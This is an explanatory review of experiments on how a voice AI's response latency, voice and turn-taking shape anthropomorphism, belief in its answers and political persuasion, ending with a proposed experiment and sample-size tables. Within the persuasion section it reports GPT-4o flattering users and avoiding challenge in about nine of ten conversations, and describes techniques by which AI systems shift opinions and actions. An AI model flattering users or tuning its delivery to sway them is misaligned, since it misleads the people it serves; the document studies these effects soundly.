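
A voice can make a machine seem more human even if its timing stays the same. In *Believing Anthropomorphism*, Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2024) had 2,165 people in the United States ask a simulated language model 20 set questions. Everyone saw the answers as text, and some also heard a computer-generated voice read them out. The answers arrived after about 2 seconds either way, so response latency cannot explain any difference between the groups.

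People who heard the voice anthropomorphised the system more and rated its answers as more accurate, although the answers were identical. They did not rate the system as more trustworthy overall or say they would be less likely to check its answers. The rise in anthropomorphism was small, at less than 1 point on a scale with a maximum of 25, or roughly 0.17 standard deviations as estimated from the test statistic.

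For comparison, the 2-second delay in the mobile phone experiment by Gnewuch and colleagues raised social presence by about 0.5 standard deviations among new users and lowered it by about 0.4 among experienced ones. The two experiments used different scales and tasks, and Cohn and colleagues added a voice to text that people could already read, which may have weakened the voice's effect. The figures therefore don't establish that timing matters more than voice, but they are a reason not to assume that it matters less, even though Lombard and Xu rank a human-sounding voice among the strongest social cues.

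In the voice experiment, people who anthropomorphised the system more also trusted it more. This is weaker evidence than it appears that seeming human increases trust, because the anthropomorphism score included a rating of the system's competence. Someone who thinks a system is competent will probably trust it whether or not it seems human, so part of the correlation comes from how the researchers built the scale.

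People hear a system's voice and timing together. LSE's *How far should we trust the voice of AI?* (2025) describes a review by Anuschka Schmitt and colleagues of why people attribute agency to voice systems, or see them as acting independently. Schmitt's team concluded that a more natural voice makes people more likely to overestimate what a system can do. Designers adjust pitch, rhythm, pace and pauses, and Schmitt told LSE that "it's rarely one feature alone" that makes a voice convincingly human.

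If these cues work in combination, the effect of a short gap may depend on the voice that follows it. A reply after 0.2 seconds might make a system with a warm, expressive voice seem more like a person, but make no difference if the voice is flat. A mismatch between timing and voice could even make the system seem less natural. Gnewuch and colleagues give the example of a character that looks human but has a mechanical voice, which can seem unnatural because its appearance leads people to expect a human one. An experiment that varies only latency, with a single voice, could therefore find an effect that does not hold for other voices.

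Better turn-taking probably makes a spoken system seem more human, but the best evidence comes from a robot that interrupted people less and also answered sooner. Participants noticed the interruptions but not the difference in speed. For a voice AI that already replies within about a second, interrupting less may therefore do more to make it seem human than cutting its latency to 0.2 seconds, although none of these experiments tested that cut on its own.

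## Whether reply speed changes belief in AI answers

Reply speed could change how much people believe an AI's answer even if it doesn't affect how human the AI seems. There are good reasons to expect an effect, but some suggest that faster replies would increase belief and others that they would reduce it.

One prediction is that an AI that answers at once should be easier to believe, because a fast reply makes the speaker seem sure and people tend to prefer confident predictions to doubtful ones. When people see someone decide slowly, they tend to infer doubt or inner conflict. *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions* (Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans, 2020) describes an experiment in which two people each found a wallet full of cash and kept it, and participants thought the one who took longer to decide was less dishonest. Ziano and Wang's finding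 that slow answers seem less sincere may have a similar cause.

The effort heuristic predicts the opposite. Kruger and colleagues demonstrated it in 2004 with two paintings by the same artist. They told some people that the first painting had taken much longer than the second, and told others the reverse. People rated a painting higher when they thought it had taken longer. If users assume that a slow AI is working on the problem, they should likewise find its answer more believable.

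### Slow algorithms and slow people

Efendić and colleagues tested both ideas in seven studies with 1,928 people. In most of them, participants read that a colleague or a statistical algorithm had predicted something, such as a product's future sales. The description said the prediction came quickly (for example, "immediately") or slowly (for example, "after a long pause"), so participants did not experience the wait themselves.

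In one study, 486 people rated the accuracy of predictions from a colleague or an algorithm on a scale from 1 to 7. Responding slowly raised the colleague's average rating from 3.34 to 4.85 but lowered the algorithm's from 4.91 to 4.69. The algorithm's drop was about a seventh the size of the colleague's gain.

Participants thought a slower prediction took more effort, whether it came from a colleague or an algorithm. However, 81% considered sales forecasting difficult for a person, and 79% considered it easy for an algorithm. The more effort they thought the colleague had made, the more accurate they thought the prediction was. Perceived effort and perceived accuracy were unrelated for the algorithm.

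This explains why slowness didn't help the algorithm, but not why slowness hurt it. If people think a machine's effort is irrelevant, a slow prediction should seem no worse than a fast one. Efendić and colleagues suggest that people may take slowness as a sign of a bug, but they did not test this.

In another study, the penalty for slowness grew with experience. The 236 participants saw twelve football predictions from a real forecasting algorithm that was described as either always fast or always slow. They rated the fast version's quality 0.44 points higher than the slow version's on the first prediction and 0.78 points higher on the last. Someone who uses a voice assistant every day has far more chances to form an opinion of its speed, though they might also get used to it.

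These are ratings of quality, which are closer to trust than to reliance. To measure reliance, Efendić and colleagues showed 200 people twelve football predictions and let them bet on three, with a bonus of £0.05 for each one that came true. Each prediction appeared with the time the algorithm had supposedly taken, either about 1 to 3 seconds or about 11 to 13. People chose fast predictions 63.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if speed made no difference.

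This is good evidence that speed can affect what people do, at least when they have little other information. Participants had to pick three predictions out of twelve, and speed was an easy way to tell them apart. British participants, who knew more about the league, chose fast predictions 59.3% of the time, compared with 67.6% for Americans. A person who asks a voice assistant one question has no faster answer to choose instead, so the effect on reliance could well be smaller.

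A further comparison suggests that slow predictions reduce trust, but fast ones don't increase it. Efendić and colleagues asked people how likely they were to disregard an algorithm and consult a colleague. Their answers averaged 3.48 out of 7 after a fast prediction and 3.90 after a slow one. A separate group of 50 people, who knew nothing about the algorithm's speed, averaged 3.54. Ziano and Wang's results on sincerity can be read similarly.

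### What difficulty explains

If people judge a wait by how hard the task seems, a slow algorithm should seem more accurate than a fast one on a difficult task. Efendić and colleagues tested this in two experiments with 100 people each. They told participants that some predictions were easy because nine or ten pieces of information were available, and that others were very difficult because only one or two were. On difficult tasks, slow predictions seemed more accurate than fast ones. On easy tasks, slow predictions seemed less accurate in one experiment and about as accurate as fast ones in the other.

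Difficulty also helps explain how people judge the speed of human answers. Matzinger and colleagues found that a long pause before answering a knowledge question made a speaker seem less knowledgeable, whereas taking longer to give a sales forecast made a colleague seem more accurate. People probably expect someone either to know a fact or not, but expect a forecast to take work.

Difficulty can't be the whole explanation, though. Even in the experiments that varied it, slowness improved ratings of the human colleague but not of the algorithm. In a supplementary study, Efendić and colleagues found the reverse of their main result for algorithms of average expertise, which seemed more accurate when slow. And a prediction can be difficult because there is too little information, whereas a language model's users are more likely to think of a question as difficult because it needs a lot of reasoning.

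Park, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users' Assessments of the Algorithm's Accuracy*, reached a more favourable conclusion about slowness. Their participants made simple visual judgements with advice from an algorithm, and the researchers varied how long the advice took to arrive. Park (2020), in *Re-examining the role of time in human-algorithm interaction*, reports that when the algorithm was slower, people followed good advice more and bad advice somewhat less. This is a better measure of reliance than how often people accept advice, because it distinguishes good advice from bad.

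Expected difficulty can explain part of this result. Efendić and colleagues cite image recognition as a task that is very easy for people but was then hard for algorithms, so a slow algorithm may have seemed suitably careful. But if so, people should also have followed the bad algorithms more.

Park's interviews suggest a better explanation, which is that participants used the wait to think about the task and compare their own estimate with the algorithm's. Participants in the experiments by Efendić and colleagues only read about a delay, so they learned that the algorithm was slow but had no extra time to think.

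A delay can therefore affect belief both by changing what users think of the machine and by giving them time to form their own view. That extra time might protect users, and Park and colleagues suggest that slowing an algorithm down may be worthwhile for decisions as important as parole. A voice AI that waits 0.8 seconds instead of 0.2 gives the user almost no extra time to think, so a difference that small probably affects belief only by changing what the user thinks of the machine.

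### Slower answers from a chatbot

None of these experiments used a language model. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* reports the most detailed test of delay in a language model's replies. Its 240 American participants all used AI assistants at least once a month. Each did three tasks with a text assistant that used OpenAI's GPT-4o. Some did creative tasks, such as writing a slogan, and the rest did advice tasks, such as improving a reply to a friend who was thinking of becoming a full-time artist.

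The researchers gave each participant a fixed delay of 2, 9 or 20 seconds before the first word of every answer. After that, the text appeared at the same rate for everyone. During the delay, the screen showed a pulsing cursor but no message that the system was thinking. GPT-4o wrote the answers live, so participants did not all see the same text, but the same model wrote every answer and the researchers assigned the delays at random.

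Participants then rated the answers from 1 to 7. The average thoughtfulness rating was 5.76 after 2 seconds, 6.09 after 9 seconds and 6.11 after 20 seconds. The average usefulness rating rose from 6.19 at 2 seconds to 6.44 at 9 seconds, but the 20-second group did not differ significantly from either of the others. Delay had no significant effect on how clear or relevant the answers seemed, or on whether the assistant seemed to understand the task or met expectations.

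The differences in thoughtfulness and usefulness are both about 0.3 standard deviations. The evidence for thoughtfulness is fairly strong (p = 0.007). The evidence for usefulness is weaker (p = 0.028), because the researchers tested seven ratings. If delay affected none of them and the ratings were independent, there would still be a 30% chance of at least one p-value below 0.05.

Trust did not differ significantly between the groups, whose average agreement with "I trust the information provided by the AI assistant" ranged from 5.80 to 6.19. Delay may still affect trust, because with about 80 people at each delay, the study had only about an even chance of detecting a difference in trust as large as the one in thoughtfulness.

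Delay also had no significant effect on how many prompts people sent or how often they copied the assistant's text. But 90% of participants copied something at least once, which left little room for an increase. Copying is also only a rough measure of reliance, because someone can copy text and then correct it. The researchers did not plant errors in the answers, so the experiment can't show whether a slow reply makes people more likely to accept a mistake.

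Only some participants' comments support the effort heuristic. About 27% noticed a delay at 2 seconds, 66% at 9 seconds and 82% at 20 seconds. Of the 140 who noticed one, 45% said it made little or no difference and 31% took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing. Others suspected a technical fault, mostly after the longest waits.

Felicia Tan, one of the researchers, told Washington Square News (2026) that a designer could make a model appear more powerful than it is by slowing it down. The results make it plausible that a slower model would seem more thoughtful, but they don't show that people would trust it more or use more of what it writes.

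Users may also have learned to associate waiting with quality. Some AI products offer a choice between quick answers and slower ones that involve more reasoning, and the slower ones can be more accurate. A delay caused by a poor connection or, as in this experiment, a timer is unrelated to the answer's quality, but users usually can't tell the difference.

*Investigating the Effects of Response Times in Human-AI Communication on User Perception* (Lavnikevich, 2026) summarises other experiments in which people watched recordings or looked at screenshots of ChatGPT recommending travel destinations. People found the recommendations more useful and satisfying after a 4-second delay than after a 30-second one. In another experiment, which compared delays of 2 and 8 seconds, people preferred the faster reply when it listed 4 destinations, but not when it listed 30. This result fits the idea that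 people accept a wait when the task seems to need it. However, participants were judging someone else's wait and gave only ratings.

### Spoken answers

In speech, long delays clearly lower people's opinion of a system, but it is less clear that they lower belief in what it says. In the virtual-reality experiment in *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents*, people rated characters that used no fillers as significantly less competent after 6.5-second delays than after 1.5-second ones. Ratings after 4-second delays did not differ significantly from either. When asked which character they liked least, 33 of the 54 people chose one with the longest delay, compared with the 18 expected by chance.

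The competence rating is an awkward measure of trust because it also covers interactivity. Participants said how far they agreed that the agent was "reliable, competent, and interactive", and a character that takes 6.5 seconds to reply is less interactive almost by definition. Participants could therefore rate it lower without thinking its information was less reliable. The researchers did not measure reliance, and the tasks, such as returning a shirt to a shop, would have tested it poorly because participants had to follow the characters' directions to finish.

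In a master's thesis at RWTH Aachen University in Germany, Lavnikevich came closer to measuring belief in spoken answers. Lavnikevich wrote 100 questions, half simple and half complex, and gave each a plausible answer. Half of the answers were wrong, such as one that named Saturn instead of Jupiter as the planet with the shortest day. Participants knew that half were wrong, but not which ones.

In the voice experiment, 34 people read each question aloud and pressed a button when they finished. A synthetic voice gave the answer after either 0.4 or 6 seconds, and they had 7 seconds to say whether they believed the answer. The recordings were the same for everyone, so only the delay varied. A separate group of 36 people did the same task in a text chat.

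Lavnikevich predicted that people would believe simple answers more after a short delay and complex answers more after a long one. The table shows the percentage of answers that people believed.

| Answers | After 0.4 s | After 6 s |
|---|---|---|
| Text, simple | 62.5% | 60.1% |
| Text, complex | 66.9% | 69.4% |
| Voice, simple | 67.0% | 65.4% |
| Voice, complex | 71.7% | 68.7% |

The text results followed the predicted pattern, but not significantly (p = 0.168). In the voice experiment, people tended to believe both kinds of answer more after the short delay, but neither this overall difference (p = 0.205) nor the predicted dependence on complexity (p = 0.569) was significant.

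The 34 people in the voice experiment believed, on average, 2.3 percentage points more answers after the short delay than after the longer one. The published test statistic implies a 95% confidence interval from about −1.3 to 5.9 points, so the true effect could be zero, a modest advantage for fast answers or a slight advantage for slow ones. A difference of 10 points is unlikely, at least for this task and for people like these, who were mostly young and well educated. If the true difference were 2.3 points, an experiment would need about 160 people to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

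Lavnikevich suggests that speech may create a stronger expectation of quick replies than text does. This is reasonable, since people answer each other much faster in speech. But the results barely support it, because the difference between the voice and text experiments is small enough to be due to chance.

Speed might matter more when people can't judge the content of an answer. Lavnikevich therefore looked separately at the one-third of questions whose answers had middling rates of belief. For simple questions in this group, voice participants believed 71.9% of answers after the short delay and 64.5% after the long one. For complex questions, the two rates were almost identical. The difference for simple questions fits the finding that Americans relied more on speed when they bet on a British football league, but it comes from only 17 questions.

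The delay had little effect on how well people told right answers from wrong ones. In the voice experiment, they judged 56.4% of answers correctly overall, not much better than guessing. Park, by contrast, found that waiting helped people use advice. The difference is probably due to the task. People making a visual judgement can form an estimate while they wait, but another 6 seconds is little help to someone who has no idea which planet has the shortest day.

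The voice participants believed 62% of the wrong answers and 68.2% of all the answers, although only 50% were correct. The gap between belief and accuracy, about 18 points, is eight times the average difference in belief between the two delays, so fluent, plausible wording may affect belief much more than speed does. But participants lost nothing by saying "yes" to a wrong answer, so believing an answer does not show that they would have acted on it.

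The setting also limits how well the results apply to live voice AI. Each exchange was a single question and answer, and 73.5% of the voice participants disagreed that it felt like a real conversation. Only 6 of the 34 said that response time had strongly influenced their judgements, while nearly all said that prior knowledge had. People aren't always aware of what influences them, though, so these reports are weaker evidence than the rates of belief.

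A more humanlike voice assistant might also make people less wary for reasons unrelated to its answers. *Humanlike design of AI voice assistants helps users disregard security risks*, a University of Kansas announcement from October 2026, describes a survey of 277 voice assistant users. Those who found their assistant more humanlike tended to enjoy it more, and those who enjoyed it more saw less security risk and were less inclined to stop using it. In the researchers' statistical model, humanlike qualities were linked to perceived risk only indirectly, through enjoyment.

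The researchers did not vary the assistants' design, so the survey can't establish causation. People who already feel safe with an assistant may enjoy it more and be more willing to describe it in human terms. The announcement also doesn't mention any measure of timing, and a person can worry less about security without believing more of what an assistant tells them. The survey does suggest that smoother conversation might make people less wary by being more enjoyable, which experiments on timing could test.

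### Seconds and milliseconds

Cutting a voice AI's latency from 1 second to 0.2 seconds, about the most common gap between speakers in human conversation, shortens the wait by 0.8 seconds. The experiments on belief and trust tested much larger differences in delay.

| Source | How people experienced the delay | Delays | Smallest difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efendić and colleagues (betting task) | Read the time on a screen | About 1–3 s and 11–13 s | About 10 s |
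| *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* | Waited in a text chat | 2, 9 and 20 s | 7 s |
| Lavnikevich | Waited for text or speech | 0.4 and 6 s | 5.6 s |
| *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* | Waited in a spoken conversation | 1.5, 4 and 6.5 s | 2.5 s |

Only Lavnikevich included a delay of less than a second, and compared it with one that would be very unusual between people. If the effect on belief in the voice experiment were real and grew steadily with the delay, cutting latency from 1 second to 0.2 would raise the share of answers believed by

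2.3 × 0.8 / 5.6 = 0.33 percentage points.

An experimenter who repeated the same task would need nearly 8,000 people to have a good chance of detecting that.

However, the effect may not grow steadily. Between people, a gap starts to suggest unwillingness at around 0.6 to 0.8 seconds, so cutting a delay from 0.9 to 0.5 seconds could matter more than cutting it from 6 seconds to 5. Belief could also be highest between the two delays Lavnikevich tested, for example at 1 second, if people think an instant answer is careless and a very slow one is a fault. The best delay may also differ from one reply to the next; Jiang and colleagues' chatbot varied its pauses to suit what the user had written.

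An experimenter could test whether reply speed changes belief by playing people the same spoken answers after 0.2, 0.6, 1 and 2 seconds. Some of the answers would be wrong, and people would be paid according to whether they act on the right ones. Having them also rate their trust in the system would show whether trust and reliance change together. Faster replies would be making people less careful if they led them to accept more answers of both kinds, but would be doing no harm if people accepted more of the right answers and no more of the wrong ones.

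## Whether timing makes voice AI more persuasive

No published experiment appears to have varied only the reply timing of a voice AI in live conversation and then measured whether people changed their opinions or behaviour. *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* comes closest, but it varied the delay in spoken conversations and measured people's impressions of the characters, not whether they changed their minds. Other studies have measured persuasion in live speech without varying the timing. One large persuasion experiment slowed an AI down, but it used text and also shortened the AI's messages.

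### A slower persuader in text

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults chat by text with one of 19 language models. Each model argued for an assigned position on a political issue, and people rated their agreement with that position on a 100-point scale before and afterwards. Some people read a 200-word message written by a model instead. Conversation was more persuasive than the message by 2.94 points (41%) for GPT-4o and 3.60 points (52%) for GPT-4.5.

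The comparison shows that conversation persuades, but it does not show that timing is the reason, because the conversations differed from the written message in more than their prompt replies. They lasted nine minutes on average, long enough for far more than 200 words of argument, and the model could answer objections as people raised them.

The content of the messages mattered a good deal. Models told to supply facts and evidence had a persuasive effect of 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Some techniques from psychology, such as framing an argument in moral terms, did worse than the simple instruction to be persuasive. Across the strategies, each additional fact-checkable claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion.

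Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with elite competitive debaters, who had researched the issues and could win cash prizes. The AI was 4.6 points more persuasive. It answered within a second with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54.

The team then made the AI write at a debater's pace. It waited an average of 92 seconds before replying and kept each reply to about 55 words. Its persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points, which left it level with debaters who had trained against it. People rated it 7.5 points more human-like on a 100-point scale.

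A minute and a half is a human-like delay for a typed argument. The AI that wrote more like a person seemed more human but persuaded less, the opposite of what we would expect if seeming human simply made an AI more persuasive. But the team changed delay and length together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

The loss of information could account for the whole fall. The slowed AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. At 0.30 points per claim, the estimate from the 2025 experiments, losing 25 claims would cost

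25 × 0.30 = 7.5 points,

which is more than the 4.2 points the AI actually lost. This is only a rough check, because each claim probably adds less when there are already many. People's ratings fit the same explanation. Ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much people had learned each fell by about 11.8 points, while ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood fell by little more than half as much.

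To separate the effect of delay from that of length, an experimenter would also need to test an AI that sends long replies slowly and one that sends short replies immediately. Even then, a clear effect of a 92-second delay would be weak evidence about voice AI, which usually replies within about 3 seconds.

### Persuasion in spoken conversation

Voice AI can change opinions. *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 616 people in Britain on their views about whether feminism has gone too far. Most talked to GPT-4o for about ten minutes through a cascaded system that they could interrupt, while a control group only recorded their own views. Everyone rated their position from 0 (not far enough) to 10 (too far) before and afterwards.

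Compared with the control group, people moved 0.96 points towards "not far enough" when the AI was told to hold that view, and 0.38 points the other way when it was told to hold the opposite view. When the AI had no assigned view, it still moved people 0.37 points towards "not far enough".

One side's arguments worked more than twice as well as the other's. What the AI said is a more likely reason than turn-taking, because every version used the same speech system. The AI responded to people's stated reasons in 85% of conversations when it argued that feminism had not gone far enough, but in 52% when it argued the opposite. In the latter conversations, it also hedged and changed the subject more often. Frantzi and colleagues add that there may be fewer widely accepted arguments for that side.

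The team also had a different AI model judge whether GPT-4o had been *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered people or avoided really challenging them. People who had a sycophantic conversation felt that the AI agreed with them more, enjoyed the conversation more and rated the AI as more persuasive, but sycophancy had no detectable relationship with how their opinions changed. This result is relevant to timing because good timing might also make a conversation more pleasant.

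This null result is imprecise, with a margin of error of about half a point either way on the 11-point scale. GPT-4o was also sycophantic in around nine out of ten conversations, which left few non-sycophantic ones for comparison. Even so, the result is a good reason not to measure persuasion by asking people how persuasive a voice was, since better timing could easily raise that rating without changing anyone's mind.

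It is unclear whether speech persuades better than text. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5 changed people's beliefs in both. However, the two most comparable groups had only 32 people using text and 24 using audio, too few for a useful comparison. Another 106 people used text, but they discussed decisions from their own lives, in conversations of varying length. The audio users also saw a transcript and spoke in clips of up to 30 seconds, so their conversations had little of the timing of ordinary talk.

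*Is voice really persuasive?*, a larger experiment with 450 people, compared a text-based shopping assistant with two voice assistants, one of which also displayed the conversation in writing. People found the text assistant more human-like, and this improved their opinion of the brand and increased their intention to buy. Speech also took more mental effort to follow, which could make people more aware that the assistant was trying to persuade them.

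Smoother timing might make people less guarded if it made speech easier to follow, but the experiment did not test this. A more natural voice might also have changed the result. Cohn and colleagues, for example, found that people anthropomorphised a system more when a voice accompanied its text.

OpenAI compared GPT-4o with human speakers in 2024. The AI's audio clips had 78% of the effect of human clips on people's opinions, while conversations with it had 65% of the effect of conversations with people, according to The Siasat Daily's *Latest AI model poses 'medium risk' for political persuasion via text*. Awkward turn-taking might have been one reason the AI was further behind in conversation, but people may also have been better at answering objections. GPT-4o is also now more than two years old.

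Researchers at Brigham Young University in the United States ran a much larger voice experiment, *The Sound of Persuasion*, in which 4,300 people had live phone conversations with AI agents. Every agent had the same instructions to change the person's view on an assigned political topic. The researchers randomly gave each agent a male- or female-sounding voice to separate the effect of the voice from that of the rhetoric.

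Averaged across messages, the voice's gender made no difference to persuasion. But female-sounding voices were less persuasive when they argued for positions that conflicted with gender stereotypes, while male-sounding voices were not.

Timing could work similarly. A quick reply might make an AI more persuasive when it is agreeing with someone but less persuasive when it is answering a serious objection, because an instant answer can seem to ignore what the person said. If researchers reported only the average effect, the two could cancel out and timing could appear to make no difference.

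### How much room information leaves for timing

If an AI persuades mainly by supplying information, shorter gaps can't add much, because gaps take up so little of a conversation. Frantzi and colleagues' conversations had about 16 turns in a little over 10 minutes. Suppose, generously, that the AI took all 16 of those turns and its gaps fell from 1 second to 0.2. That would save

16 × 0.8 = 12.8 s,

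or about 2% of the conversation. In the 2025 text experiments, one version of GPT-4o made about 25 checkable claims per conversation when it had instructions to use facts. An extra 2% would be half a claim, which at 0.30 points per claim is worth 0.15 points.

Speech also limits how much information an AI can deliver. At an ordinary speaking rate of 150 words a minute, the 294-word replies that beat the debaters would each take nearly two minutes to say. A voice AI therefore can't fully use the speed and volume that seem to explain the text models' success.

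This calculation covers only the time saved, and timing could matter in other ways. In the debater study, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion between 13 groups of human and AI persuaders. That doesn't rule out a large effect of timing, because apart from the slowed version, the AI always replied almost instantly, and a factor that stays constant can't explain variation.

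Timing might also affect whether people think of objections to what they hear. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the AI's long, rapid messages may have left people less opportunity to do so. A voice AI that starts speaking 0.2 seconds after the user stops also leaves almost no silence for thinking, although the user can think while it talks and can often interrupt.

There is some evidence against this explanation. Opinions that people adopt without much thought tend to fade faster, so if it were right, the AI's effect should have faded faster than the human persuaders'. Instead, the AI kept at least as large a share of its effect. When the team contacted people again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' from 7.3 points to 0.4.

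The same paper cites a large experiment in which careful, non-judgmental listening did not make video conversations more persuasive. Backchannels and well-judged pauses can make a voice AI seem attentive, but if real listening by a person does not add to persuasion, the appearance of it in a machine probably adds little, at least in a single conversation about politics.

Timing may have more room to affect what people do. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, had AI models try to persuade people by text to support and sign real petitions, using their own names and email addresses. Across two experiments with 14,779 people, the conversations raised the signing rate by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points.

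The versions of the AI that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second. With so few points, a moderate correlation could have gone undetected. The 95% confidence interval for the first experiment runs from about −0.5 to 0.55.

Another result, from the second experiment, strengthens the evidence for a separation between attitudes and actions. Telling the AI to give people information about the issue was among the best ways to raise support for the petition but the worst way to get signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 points for a strategy that combined several techniques, such as stirring emotions and helping people plan how to act.

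If information isn't what gets people to act, the manner of a conversation, including its timing, is more likely to matter. But all eight strategies worked fairly well, and the best beat the worst by only 7.5 points. Since quite different approaches produced similar numbers of signatures, changing the pauses between turns by less than a second might make very little difference. An experiment on timing would still need to measure behaviour, because results for attitudes might not predict it.

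### Pauses, speaking rate and voice

Research on human speakers shows that delivery can affect persuasion. *Voice Persuades* (2019) reports experiments in which people became more persuasive when they used their voices to persuade, mainly through volume, which made them seem more confident. Pauses within a turn, which unlike volume are a matter of timing, also seem to affect persuasion.

*The Power of Pausing* (2016) analysed hundreds of customer service calls and found that customers were more satisfied when employees paused more often while speaking. The researchers then varied how often speakers paused in live problem-solving conversations and found similar effects. They suggest that pauses encourage listeners to say "yeah" or "okay", and that giving these small signs of agreement leads them to see the speaker more positively.

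This is good evidence that timing can change how a speaker comes across in live conversation, although being satisfied with a speaker is different from being persuaded by them. A voice AI could benefit only if it recognised the listener's "yeah" as a backchannel and kept speaking.

Pauses may also affect what people agree to do. In a podcast for Scientific American, Nicholson describes research by José Benki and colleagues on how interviewers persuade people to take part in surveys. Even interviewers who paused often had more success than those who were perfectly fluent, while varying their pitch made no difference. Interviewers who pause often may differ from fluent ones in other ways, so this is weaker causal evidence than an experiment would give. Perfectly fluent interviewers may have sounded scripted, and a voice AI that never hesitates could have the same problem.

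Speaking rate is separate from response latency. Older experiments on speaking rate are often hard to interpret because a person who tries to talk faster may also change their volume or pitch, and speeding up a recording can make it sound unnatural.

Speaking rate affects how much an AI can say much more than the gaps between turns do. Speaking at 180 words a minute instead of 150 delivers 20% more words in the same time, while shorter gaps would make room for only 2% more. The effect of a small difference in speaking rate between two versions of a voice AI could therefore easily be mistaken for an effect of response latency.

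The sound of the voice can cause the same confusion. A researcher interviewed for Nautilus' *The Dangers of AI Voice Clones* reports that people find an AI voice more persuasive when its *timbre*, the quality that distinguishes one voice from another at the same pitch, resembles their own.

### Longer exposure

Timing could matter more over months than in a single conversation, because it may affect how often people talk to a system. *Mitigating Response Delays* found that longer delays made people less willing to interact with a character again. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that people's exposure to messages usually varies far more than the persuasiveness of each message. If better timing doubled the number of conversations without making any of them more persuasive, the AI's total influence could still grow considerably, provided the effects add up. Nobody yet knows whether they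 do, and the large decay after 5 to 10 months suggests that a single conversation has only a small lasting effect.

In longer studies, researchers have examined emotional dependence more than persuasion. In 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a four-week randomised trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT through text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice. At first, the voice versions seemed to leave people less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than text did. These advantages shrank among people who used the chatbot heavily, especially with the neutral voice.

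The trial is therefore not straightforward evidence that a more human way of talking makes people dependent. People chose how much to use the chatbot, so heavy users may have differed from light users before the trial began. The trial also did not vary reply timing, and it ran before GPT-Live brought full-duplex conversation to ChatGPT.

OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) reports a test of how its models respond when users show signs of relying on them emotionally. GPT-Live-1 scored 0.82 and the model behind Advanced Voice Mode scored 0.88, where a higher score means safer responses, but the difference was not statistically significant. OpenAI built the test from difficult real conversations, chosen because older models had not yet given ideal responses, so the scores don't measure how often problems arise in ordinary use.

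The test also evaluates the model's replies, not its effects on users. A model could give a suitable reply every time and still be so easy to talk to that some users come to depend on it. To find out whether the new timing has that effect, OpenAI would have to give one group of users the older timing and a comparable group the newer timing, then follow both over time.

### The missing experiment

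An experimenter could test timing directly by keeping the model, its instructions about what to argue, the voice and the speaking rate the same for everyone, and varying only the gap before each reply. The system would prepare every reply as fast as it could, then hold it until the assigned time. Otherwise a longer gap might give the model time to produce a better argument.

One group might hear gaps of about 0.3 seconds, with longer ones before difficult answers, as in human conversation. Two more groups could hear gaps of about 1 second and 2.5 seconds respectively, with similar variation. A fourth could hear the first group's gaps in shuffled order, so that their length no longer matched the difficulty of the answer. Comparing the first and fourth groups would show whether fitting each gap to the answer matters as well as overall speed. A control group would talk to the AI about an unrelated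 topic, so the experimenter could measure how much the other conversations persuaded people.

Interruptions would be hard to control. A system that answers after 0.3 seconds will interrupt users more often when they pause than one that waits 2.5 seconds, so the groups would differ in interruptions as well as gaps. Users could press a button when they finish speaking, as they did in Lavnikevich's experiment on belief in spoken answers, but that makes the conversation less natural. It may be best to run the experiment both with and without the button and see whether the results agree.

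The experimenter also has to decide when conversations end. A faster system fits slightly more argument into a fixed ten minutes, so ending after a fixed number of turns is a better test of timing. Counting the claims made in each group's conversations would show whether timing had still changed the content.

People would rate their agreement with a position on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, and again a month later. They could also sign a real petition. Questions about how human or sincere the AI seemed should come last, so they don't draw attention to the timing before people give their opinions.

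A standard rule gives the number of people needed in each group:

*n* = 16 × variance / difference².

This gives an 80% chance of detecting a true difference at the usual 5% significance level. The 16 comes from 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², which is 15.7. If opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points and timing changes them by 2 points, then

*n* = 16 × 25² / 2² = 2,500.

The effect may be smaller than 2 points, because slowing the text AI by 92 seconds and cutting about four-fifths of its words reduced its effect by only 4.2 points. Halving the expected effect quadruples the required group size.

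Adjusting for people's ratings before the conversation can reduce these numbers, because those ratings predict much of how people answer afterwards. If the correlation between the two ratings is *r*, the experimenter can multiply *n* by 1 − *r*². In Frantzi and colleagues' control group, *r* was 0.94. It would probably be lower among people who had talked to a persuasive AI, since some would change their minds much more than others, so 0.8 may be a more realistic guess. The table gives the number of people needed in each group.

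| Effect of timing (points) | Ignoring earlier ratings | *r* = 0.8 | *r* = 0.94 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 625 | 225 | 73 |
| 2 | 2,500 | 900 | 291 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 3,600 | 1,164 |
| 0.5 | 40,000 | 14,400 | 4,656 |

The Brigham Young experiment shows that live phone conversations with thousands of people are practical. An experiment that split 4,300 people equally between two kinds of timing could detect an effect of about 1.3 points if *r* were 0.8. It would have almost no chance of detecting the 0.15 points that the time saved by shorter gaps might add. Detecting an effect that small would take about 160,000 people per group.

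Signing a petition is a yes-or-no outcome, so it needs a separate calculation. If about half of people sign, the variance is 0.25, and detecting a 5-percentage-point difference takes 16 × 0.25 / 0.05² = 1,600 people per group. Detecting a 2-point difference takes 10,000 per group.

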